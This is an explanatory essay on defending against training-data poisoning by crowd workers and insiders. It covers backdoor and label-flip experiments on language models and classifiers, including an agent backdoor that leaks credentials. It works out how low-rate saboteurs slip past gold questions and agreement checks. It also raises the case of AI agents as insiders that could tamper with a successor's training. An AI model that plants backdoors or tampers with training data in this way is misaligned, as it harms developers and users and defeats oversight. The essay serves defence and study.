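# Defending against data poisoning by crowd workers and insiders

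## What is data poisoning, and who is placed to do it?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, changes or mislabels a machine-learning model's training examples so that the finished model does something the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces the idea to 2006, when researchers showed how to corrupt a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, then image recognition and language models.

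The same catalogue describes poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases it lists involve outsiders feeding data to systems that kept learning from the public. In 2016, for example, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than 24 hours. Crowd workers and insiders, however, can get control over training through their work. Crowd workers, whom companies pay per task through a platform or vendor to label or rate data, have a little. Insiders, meaning people (and lately AI agents) with authorised access to an organisation's data, code or training systems, can have a great deal.

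### How a model learns, and from whom

Suppose a toll road operator wants a camera that bills trucks and ignores deer. The operator collects 10,000 photographs and pays workers to label each one "truck" or "deer". Each photograph and its label form one training example. The classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds a photograph to the classifier and compares the output with the label using a loss function, which gives a larger number the worse they match. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for the whole set, usually many times.

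Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label matches what the photograph shows. If a worker has marked a truck as a deer, training lowers the loss by moving the weights towards "deer" for that photograph. The usual safeguard is to hold back some labelled photographs and test the trained classifier on them. But *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019), an older review of attacks and defences, allows for an attacker who plants bad examples in the test set too. This is possible because the same workers label both sets.

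A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained in stages. In pretraining, the developer gathers text, much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody has to label the text, because the next token serves as the label. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any team could read. The stages after pretraining are together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of example answers that people write to show how a good assistant responds. The developer also collects preference data, for which a person sees two answers to the same question and records which is better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices to score new answers, then uses the scores to train the language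 model further towards answers that score well. Anthropic describes the training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as pretraining followed by "substantial post-training".

A model's training data can come from many kinds of supplier. According to model documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a university centre's scoring of the company's openness, the data for the older Claude 4 models came from the public web, third parties, data-labelling services and paid contractors, users who had opted in, and Anthropic itself.

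In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors in AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that outsiders can poison pretraining text, since anyone can publish a web page. Outsiders cannot ensure, however, that the page enters the training set or survives filtering. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so they argue that poisoning it takes inside access, except through routes such as users' thumbs-up ratings. They also think developers probably vet this data less strictly than web text, which is plausible, though they cite no measurement. Their distinction between insiders and outsiders seems too simple, because a contractor who writes example answers supplies post-training data every working day without an employee's access to anything else.

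How much a poisoner can change depends on their task. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), someone who writes an answer controls the text itself, while someone who compares two finished answers can only flip the label that records which is preferred.

### Three aims

The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make a model less accurate overall. For example, a toll-road worker with a grudge might label photographs at random. If enough labels are wrong, the toll camera will mistake deer for vehicles and fail to charge trucks. Vassilev and colleagues note that this kind of attack may require a large percentage of bad examples and that the harm usually shows up in ordinary accuracy measurements. The operator will therefore usually notice the problem, though perhaps only after paying to train the model.

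An attacker may instead want the model to make errors only on chosen inputs. For example, a haulier might want its own green trucks to pass without being charged. The poison would be photographs of those trucks labelled "deer", and all other trucks would still be billed. Overall accuracy would barely change, because few of the test photographs show green trucks. If the same worker also mislabelled those test photographs, the model's errors on them would be counted as correct answers. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

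The remaining aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, called the trigger. On the toll road, the trigger might be a yellow sticker on the bumper. The classifier would label any truck with the sticker as a deer and let it pass free, but the same truck would be billed without the sticker. An operator who tests only on trucks without stickers would not detect the backdoor. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. If 97 of 100 trucks with stickers pass free, the rate is 97%. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, can be very low.

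The trigger in a language model is often a word or phrase. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) also describes attacks triggered by sentence structure or by a topic such as politics. The resulting behaviour can be loosely defined too, such as including an insult in the answer. In such attacks, a defender has no fixed string to search for.

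### Changing the label, or changing the picture

In a classic backdoor attack, the attacker changes both parts of a training example, adding the sticker to the photograph and altering its label. Some attackers control only one part. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, someone who uploads files to a malware-scanning service chooses the file, but antivirus software supplies the label. Researchers call this kind of poison clean-label because a human checker would find every label correct. A crowd worker who labels photographs, by contrast, can change only the labels.

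A worker who can change labels but not pictures can still plant a backdoor. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reran a published attack called FLIP on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. One of the attack's aims, like the toll cheat's, is to pass trucks off as deer. With 1,500 labels changed (3% of the set) and no pictures altered, the trained classifier labelled 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, compared with 0.1% after training on clean labels. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. A defender who inspects the training pictures for tampering will find nothing, because only the labels were changed.

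I would not read this as a picture of what one dishonest worker can do.

The attacker in the experiment trains models on all the pictures, then picks the 1,500 labels from anywhere in the set. Someone with write access to the whole label file has that choice, but a worker who sees a few hundred photographs, in an order the platform decides, has nothing like it. The result also depends on the trigger. Dey and Islam reached 99.7% with a faint wave pattern across the whole picture, but only 32.4% with a small patch in the corner, for which the inventors of FLIP had reported 99.9%.

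### Who has which powers

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. It expressly includes contractors and vendors with regular access, so a project manager at a labelling company qualifies. A worker who logs in to a platform, labels forty photographs and never learns the client's name barely fits the definition, if at all. For a defender, a person's job title matters less than what the job lets them do. The table lists typical positions, though arrangements vary between companies.

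| | Crowd worker | Contractor or vendor staff | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can see** | The task page and its instructions | Whole batches, often the quality checks | Datasets, filters, training code, sometimes weights | Whatever its permissions open |
| **Can change** | Own labels, ratings or written answers | Own work, sometimes other workers' answers before delivery | Examples, labels, filters, code | Any file its account can write to |
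| **How much** | Own share of the tasks | A batch or a whole project | Up to the entire dataset | Up to the entire dataset, at machine speed |
| **Traces left** | Account, timestamps, disagreement with other workers | The vendor's records, which the client may not hold | Access logs, code reviews, file histories, where the company keeps them | Activity logs, where the company keeps them |

A crowd worker who submits bad labels is most likely to be caught by disagreeing with other workers. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform label each post and checked how often each worker agreed with the majority of the other seven. Low agreement suggested that a worker had labelled posts without reading them. This check will miss changes made by an engineer who edits the label file after the workers finish, because it only compares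 the labels the workers submitted.

Insiders face other obstacles. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) describe an insider who has privileged access to parts of the training process but must get past code review, data audits, access restrictions and pre-release tests. However, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that an insider with legitimate access does not need to break in, as an outsider would, and mentions an intern at ByteDance accused of sabotaging model training. The obstacles may not be enough. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers concede that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service.

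AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own with access to files and tools, fit poorly into official definitions of an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model with authorised access poses the same kind of risk as a person with it. Yet most of the US government's definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover an agent. CISA added material on AI to its insider guide in 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine describes that material as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive, which sounds as if it treats AI as a tool someone uses rather than as an insider with its own access. Banerjee and Aarne raise the possibility most relevant to poisoning, that a model with its own goals might tamper with the training of its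 successor. In mid-2026 they thought current models probably could not do this, but expected that to change soon.

People with access can also do harm unintentionally. Security Today's account of insider threats includes negligence and accidents, and Pistillo and colleagues extend the point to models, which also make mistakes. Strictly speaking, poisoning is deliberate, but a defender looking at a wrong label seldom knows whether it was deliberate or a mistake.

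### Detection rates and the points of defence

Two numbers describe how well a search for poison went. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags wrongly. Suppose 100 of the toll operator's 10,000 photographs are poisoned:

- The detector flags 90 of the 100 poisoned photographs: true positive rate 90%.
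- It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones: false positive rate 5%.

The detector has flagged 585 photographs, but only 90 of them, about 15%, are poisoned, and it has missed another ten. When poison is rare, even a small error rate on the clean majority can produce more false alarms than correct detections. The operator must recheck or discard 495 clean photographs, and if workers lose pay when their photographs are flagged, honest workers will bear most of the loss.

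A defender can act on people and access, on the data, or on the trained model. Acting on people and access means deciding who may label, who may write to which file, and what the logs record. Acting on the data means searching for suspicious examples before training and keeping a provenance record of where each example came from and who changed it. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lists methods that reduce the influence of unreliable examples during training.

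Miller and colleagues distinguish between a dataset that was clean until someone, such as an insider, altered it and one that may have been poisoned from the start. If a clean earlier version exists, a defender can test whether later additions make the classifier worse. This test works better for detecting general damage than for detecting a backdoor. Crowd-labelled data usually has no clean earlier version, because the poison arrives with the labels.

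A defender can also test the trained model before release and, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend, monitor it in use. Models are harder to repair than ordinary software. Zingg and colleagues report that light methods, such as further training to remove a fault, are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault better. Only retraining from scratch is certain to work, they write, but retraining on the same data will bring a backdoor back unless someone has found the poison.

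## How few poisoned examples are enough?

Poison is harder to find when an attack needs less of it. According to Anthropic, most earlier research assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. If that were true, larger datasets would be harder to poison, because the attacker would have to produce more material as the amount of clean text grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning at that time. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried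 half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues tested about the simplest possible backdoor, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly garbled.

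The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes, while text without the trigger stayed coherent. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

### Why more clean data did not dilute the poison

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the training tokens, a share that earlier work had assumed, would need about 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. In the experiment, 250 were enough for both. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier as datasets grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to insert poisoned documents and the number needed hardly changes.

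The larger models were trained on more clean text, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden any protective effect of the extra clean text. The fine-tuning experiments are a cleaner test because the model stayed the same while the data grew. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. According to a formula they fitted to these results, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. When they used poisoned examples to make the older GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German, between 50 and 90 of them brought the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000,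 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

None of these numbers is a safe limit. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

One likely reason dilution fails is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger. If the toll operator adds a million correctly labelled photographs of trucks without yellow stickers, none of them contradicts the rule that a sticker means "deer". Only correctly labelled photographs of trucks with stickers would do that, and the operator has no reason to collect them. Some other effects of poisoning do depend on the share of poisoned examples, including the general loss of quality measured in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) and the hidden favouritism studied in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues,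 2026).

Clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion weights on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the same model had written the lists for a user called Michael, under instructions to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

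Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training can attach the German to either. It mostly attaches it to the task, which does not come up in normal conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name. They put this into a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1:

strength = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

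Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean examples of the same kind. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the model's original behaviour, for the task and for the trigger respectively. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76, and no further amount of clean data can raise it above 0.77. This limit depends on p alone, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

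The formula is too simple for small doses of poison. With only 500 poisoned lists, close to the minimum that worked at all, heavy dilution helped the defender. The best rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rates showed no such decline, even with 400,000 clean lists. A developer might therefore dilute away a very small dose, but cannot know in advance whether the dose is small enough. Training a test model on a supplier's batch alone cannot show that the batch is safe either, because the backdoor may appear only after the batch is mixed with other data.

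### Harder behaviours need more poison

Gibberish is easy to teach but of limited use to an attacker. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more damaging behavior in an AI agent. Once the date in its instructions reached a chosen year, the agent completed the user's task but also sent the user's login credentials to an outsider. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181.

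No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, defined as a success rate of at least 90%, even when nearly half the training set was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples predicted the outcome, but their share of the training set did not. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold.

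Near the threshold, four runs with the same mix of data, differing only in their random starting point, ended with backdoor success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning. The share of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which makes them far easier to catch.

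*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that fits the near-constant rule least well. The team poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agents download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack success rate was 0% at all three model sizes tested, from 600 million to 4 billion weights.

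For the largest model, trained on 100 billion tokens, the attack's success rate was 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents and 0.8% with 50,000. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the text, it was 20%. A different trigger, one that occurs naturally in some users' requests, reached 92.7% at the same 0.1%. These rates overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them ran the program. For a single attempt, the 92.7% falls to 50.9%.

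Using 50,000 poisoned documents gave 20.8% in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% in the larger model trained on 100 billion. If only the number of documents mattered, the two results should be about equal. Dilution could explain the difference, but so could luck, because each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of the larger model at the 0.1% level ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The claim that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough is well supported for simple behaviours. Whether it holds for complicated behaviours planted in pretraining is an open question, and 250 documents is certainly too few in this setting.

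### Does the backdoor survive later training?

Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining and did not test whether it survives post-training. For the backdoor that makes a model switch to German, they found that more pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly and fine-tuning weakened it much faster. Fine-tuning on 100 or more examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights.

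This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer cannot write them without knowing what was planted. Hu and colleagues' post-training was clean but did not target their backdoor, and it had almost no effect on it. With the natural trigger, the backdoor's success rate in their largest model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training.

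The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived post-training more strongly in larger models, with 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% at their three sizes, from smallest to largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 15 poisoned fine-tuning examples reliably planted a backdoor in a model with 7 billion weights, compared with 23 for one with 1.5 billion. But in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), where the poison made models prefer one name over another, larger models lost more of the effect in fine-tuning. The smallest, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of it, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

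All of these models are small. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, which extrapolates across several orders of magnitude. They may be right, but nobody has published a pretraining experiment of this kind anywhere near that scale.

### What a random inspection would find

Suppose 250 of a developer's 10 million training examples are poisoned, and the developer pays people to inspect a random 1%. Each poisoned example has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all 250 are left out is 0.99^250, or about 8%, so the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one.

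This test is hard to carry out. The sample contains 100,000 examples, of which 2.5 on average are poisoned. At thirty seconds each, one person would need about 21 working weeks to read them. The chance of catching at least one poisoned example is 92% if the inspector recognises every one on sight, but 71% if they recognise half and 22% if they recognise one in ten. An inspector who wrongly flags 1% of clean examples will also report about 1,000 of them alongside the two or three poisoned ones.

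Catching one poisoned example doesn't remove the others. After a perfect inspection of 1% of the dataset, about 247 of the 250 remain, which is still about as many as the gibberish backdoor needed. To get down to 100, the number with which the attack failed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, a developer relying on random inspection would have to check 60% of the dataset, or 6 million examples, without missing any poison. Automatic filters can process that many, but they also have to be able to detect the poison.

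### One person can supply enough

Anthropic argues that the low number helps attackers less than one might think, because an outsider's main obstacle is getting any particular document into the training set, not writing enough documents. That is a fair point about outsiders, but a company has already removed this obstacle for the people it pays to produce training data.

A contractor who writes 20 example answers a day produces 250 in two and a half weeks and 1,000 in ten weeks. An engineer who can write to the data files could add either number in one edit. Both work on data for the later stages of training, so their poison has to persist through less further training than a poisoned web page does. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route into fine-tuning data, but say the practical side of such an attack has been studied less.

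The figure of 250 applies to crowd workers who write both the request and the answer, not to those who only label. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can change the chosen examples in any way, including by adding a trigger. A labeller cannot add a trigger, and the label-only attack that Dey and Islam reran took 1,500 labels. A few hundred wrong labels from a labeller could still do harm.

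When the poison comes from one person, inspection is much more useful if there is a record of who wrote each example. Suppose the 250 poisoned examples are all among 5,000 that one contractor wrote. Without the record, an inspector who finds one poisoned example removes it and leaves the other 249. With the record, the inspector can have the contractor's other 4,999 examples checked, which takes about a week of work at thirty seconds each.

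## Why is a malicious crowd worker hard to tell from a careless one?

A record of who wrote each example helps only after somebody has found the first poisoned one, which is difficult on a crowd platform because wrong labels are normal. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) attribute honest mistakes to limits in workers' expertise, background knowledge and experience. They add that some tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, may have no objectively right answer.

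In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two kinds of worker by intent. An unreliable worker makes mistakes unintentionally, while a malicious one chooses which answers to falsify. The platform receives only the answers, so it can't observe that intent directly.

### The usual checks

| Check | Honest problem it catches | Why an attacker can pass |
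|---|---|---|
| **Qualification test:** a short exam before paid work starts | Workers who lack the skill or misread the instructions | The attacker has the skill and answers the exam honestly |
| **Gold questions:** tasks whose right answers the requester already knows, mixed in with the rest | Guessing, haste, fatigue | Most false answers fall on tasks that are not gold |
| **Agreement:** how often a worker's labels match other workers' labels on the same items | Random clicking, a misunderstood category | A few false labels barely lower the average |
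| **Reputation score:** the share of past work that requesters accepted | Habitual carelessness | Honest work earns a good score first, or the attacker buys an account that has one |
| **Identity check:** documents, a phone number, sometimes a face scan | People working from outside the country or language area the project needs | The check establishes who opened the account, not who uses it or why |

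These checks work well against crude attackers and people who are bad at the job. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023) that a worker who submits random labels or contradicts everyone else is easy to detect. Honest workers are usually the majority, so software that combines the labels learns to give that worker little weight.

The haulier's accomplice on the toll road would instead label deer, vans and red trucks carefully and lie only about green trucks. Tahmasebian and colleagues model this behaviour with a "disguise" setting that makes their simulated attackers answer some tasks correctly as cover.

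### What gold questions can catch

If 10% of the tasks are gold and a worker falsifies two, the chance that neither is gold is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With ten falsified tasks, the chance that none is gold is still 35%.

Answering a gold question wrong does not expose a saboteur either. Among honest workers who are right 90% of the time, only 12% would answer 20 gold questions without a mistake. The platform therefore has to allow some wrong answers, and a saboteur can get an extra one wrong without exceeding the limit.

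This arithmetic also holds only if the gold questions resemble the tasks the attacker cares about. If no gold photograph shows a green truck, the accomplice can lie about every green truck without failing a gold question. Gold questions are more useful if the requester considers who would profit from a wrong label and writes some for those cases. The requester also has to replace them regularly, because workers who share information may learn to recognise old ones.

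Instead of reacting to single mistakes, a platform can track each worker's accuracy. Suppose honest workers are 90% accurate, and one of them starts to falsify one answer in 45, which lowers their accuracy to 88%. The platform is willing to flag 5% of honest workers by mistake and wants to catch 90% of workers like this one. The standard formula for the number of checked answers is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 1.282 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / (0.90 − 0.88)]² ≈ 2,070

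The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 90%. The square roots measure how much a worker's score varies by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap in accuracy, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. If 10% of tasks are gold, collecting 2,070 checked answers takes 20,700 tasks.

Few crowd workers give that many answers. In Chen and colleagues' four real datasets, the average worker gave between 49 and 235. For the ImageNet photograph collection, Ibrahim and colleagues cite about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers, or about 560 each. Even if a requester could check all 235 answers from one worker, it would catch the 88% worker only about a quarter of the time. With 10% gold, it can check only 23 or 24 answers, which is close to useless for catching that worker.

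Assuming that every honest worker is 90% accurate also favors the defender. In the two real datasets that Tahmasebian and colleagues used, normal workers averaged about 79% and 80% accuracy. A saboteur with 88% accuracy would have looked more accurate than most of them.

Gold questions do limit how fast one account can submit false labels, so an attacker who needs many false labels mainly needs many accounts. A worker who falsifies a third of their answers falls to 60% accuracy, which about 14 checked answers are enough to detect. At the safer rate of one false answer in 45, a worker with 235 answers plants about five false labels. The label-only backdoor that Dey and Islam reran needed 1,500, which would take nearly 290 such accounts, and more if other workers correctly label the same pictures.

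### Accounts for sale

There is a market for worker accounts. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undated investigation by the European digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, followed Facebook posts offering accounts on Outlier, which is owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, and on other platforms including Prolific. Most of the trade seems to be about wages. Platforms pay more in Europe and North America, so people elsewhere rent or buy accounts there and often split the pay with the owner.

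Workers supply a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details to open an Outlier account. An AlgorithmWatch reporter let a broker with a Kenyan phone number begin an application in the name of a Spanish resident. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. If he had continued, Outlier would have checked the Spanish resident's documents, but someone else would have done the work.

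The broker said that he obtained ten accounts a day. Sellers may exaggerate, and another one took $100 from the reporter and delivered nothing. Even so, at least 100 Facebook groups offered real or fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider. About 40 of those groups were taken down for breaking Facebook's rules.

One person who controls several accounts also undermines the agreement check. In one of the datasets that Tahmasebian and colleagues used, each item received three labels. If two of the three come from the same person, the honest worker is the one who disagrees with the majority, and the honest worker's score falls. This is the simplest form of collusion, and separate workers who coordinate in a chat group can produce the same result.

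Platforms catch some of this. A man who managed a team of workers in Kenya complained to AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not work out how. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors "real-time behavioral signals", which may have given him away.

Stricter identity checks would be of limited help. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that criminals sell complete invented identities that can pass such checks, for as little as $200. A real person can also pass any check at sign-up and then rent out the account. Repeated face scans during work would be harder to get around, but honest workers already object to how much data platforms collect. *KI-selskap samler inn arbeidernes persondata* (Nag, 2026), an article in the Norwegian newspaper Klassekampen, describes a French report in which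 people who train AI models said they often had to give their employer biometric data. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data-protection law, partly over biometric checks on Outlier, according to *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

### The vendor in between

The company that trains the model often runs none of these checks itself. It pays a vendor, the vendor recruits through a platform, and the account holder may pass the work to someone else. Each step removes information the company would need to investigate a bad batch.

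Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts an investigation by the magazine Inc. into the data vendor Scale AI. According to the company's internal documents from 2023 and 2024, contractors on a Google project submitted gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning. The project was supposed to use experts, but a former manager said that nobody verified their degrees and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some people whom the company caught came back by disguising their location. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said that it had removed spam before anything reached customers. A customer who receives only the finished data can't easily tell who is right.

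The vendor's screening also produced false alarms. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left confidential project files open to anyone on the web. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that the files included lists of workers suspected of "cheating" and of others "mistakenly banned". Outsiders could also edit some of the files, which threatens data integrity more than any single dishonest worker does.

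### Answers written by chatbots

Many workers now have a chatbot do the task. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers who work with language data about collecting written answers from crowd workers. Of these, 44% had noticed chatbot use in their own data. The share of answers written by chatbots could be far lower than that, or higher than researchers think, since good chatbot answers go unnoticed. The researchers most often detected chatbot use by a distinctive writing style or suspiciously fast completion. Writing style is little help when the worker only picks a label, though completion time might be.

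Survey platforms face the same problem with some of the same workers. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers surveys, and it passed quality checks 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that warnings about AI contamination overstate the case. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a separate analysis found chatbots were not yet infiltrating survey data. Employees of Prolific, which sells access to survey-takers, helped write both the reply and the analysis, though an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous. The two sides are compatible, because Westwood's experiment measured what an agent can do, not how many are in use.

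Chatbot answers can look better than honest ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowd workers each classified up to 20 texts taken from published studies. They disagreed more on ambiguous texts, and they matched other human coders less well than language models did. A worker who pastes in a chatbot's labels may therefore pass an agreement check more easily than one who reads the texts. A saboteur could also use a chatbot for the honest part of the work, with almost no effort. A platform that bans everyone below some level of agreement will lose honest workers who were given ambiguous texts.

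### Judging workers by their behaviour

A platform can look at how an account behaves instead of checking its answers. The most thorough test of this idea is old and did not involve data labellers. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied 28,947 accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo whose owners had taken money to spread spam or follow customers' accounts. The profiles looked ordinary, and more than three quarters of the accounts had been active for at least a year. But the accounts had few conversations and posted in bursts and at unusually regular intervals.

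The researchers trained several classifiers on 35 such features. The best one separated the paid accounts from ordinary ones with 95% accuracy, and with 99% accuracy for the most active workers, who had each completed more than 100 tasks.

They then simulated workers who adapt by imitating ordinary users. Among workers who knew everything about the detector, 20–50% escaped by changing a single well-chosen feature, depending on the classifier, and 99% escaped by changing five. More realistic workers, who knew how ordinary users behave but could not test themselves against the detector, did much worse. Even against the weakest classifier, they had to change about 15 features to reach comparable rates. Keeping the signals secret is therefore an effective defence here, which fits the case of the team manager puzzled by his 40 blocked accounts.

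The detector was a trained model, so it could be poisoned too. Wang and colleagues had taken their examples of paid accounts from the public records of the sites that organised the spam. They simulated site operators adding ordinary users' accounts to those records, which taught the detector to flag ordinary users. When the records held as many planted accounts as paid ones, the false alarm rate of the previously most accurate classifier rose by more than 10 percentage points. Planting accounts of a carefully chosen type could raise the error by more than 20 points. A labelling platform should check its earlier bans by hand before training a fraud detector on the banned accounts.

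All of these attacks were simulations on one network, Weibo, and the original success in detecting paid spammers there may not carry over to labelling. The spammers stood out because Weibo's other users were there for pleasure. On a labelling platform everyone works for money, so honest workers also log in for a batch, answer in bursts and talk to nobody.

False alarms would also outnumber correct detections, as in the toll operator's search for poisoned photographs. Even for the heavy workers, the best detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary accounts. At that rate, a platform with 10 saboteurs among 10,000 workers would wrongly flag about 120 honest people.

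### How often is it deliberate?

The evidence suggests that most bad labels have nothing to do with sabotage. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for pay. Many apparent bots turned out to be people with poor English who wanted the money. American data workers interviewed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union Communications Workers of America, complain of time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation, all of which lead well-meaning people to produce wrong labels. The spam on Scale AI's Google project also looks like an attempt to get paid without doing the work. None of these accounts describes a worker who was trying to corrupt a model.

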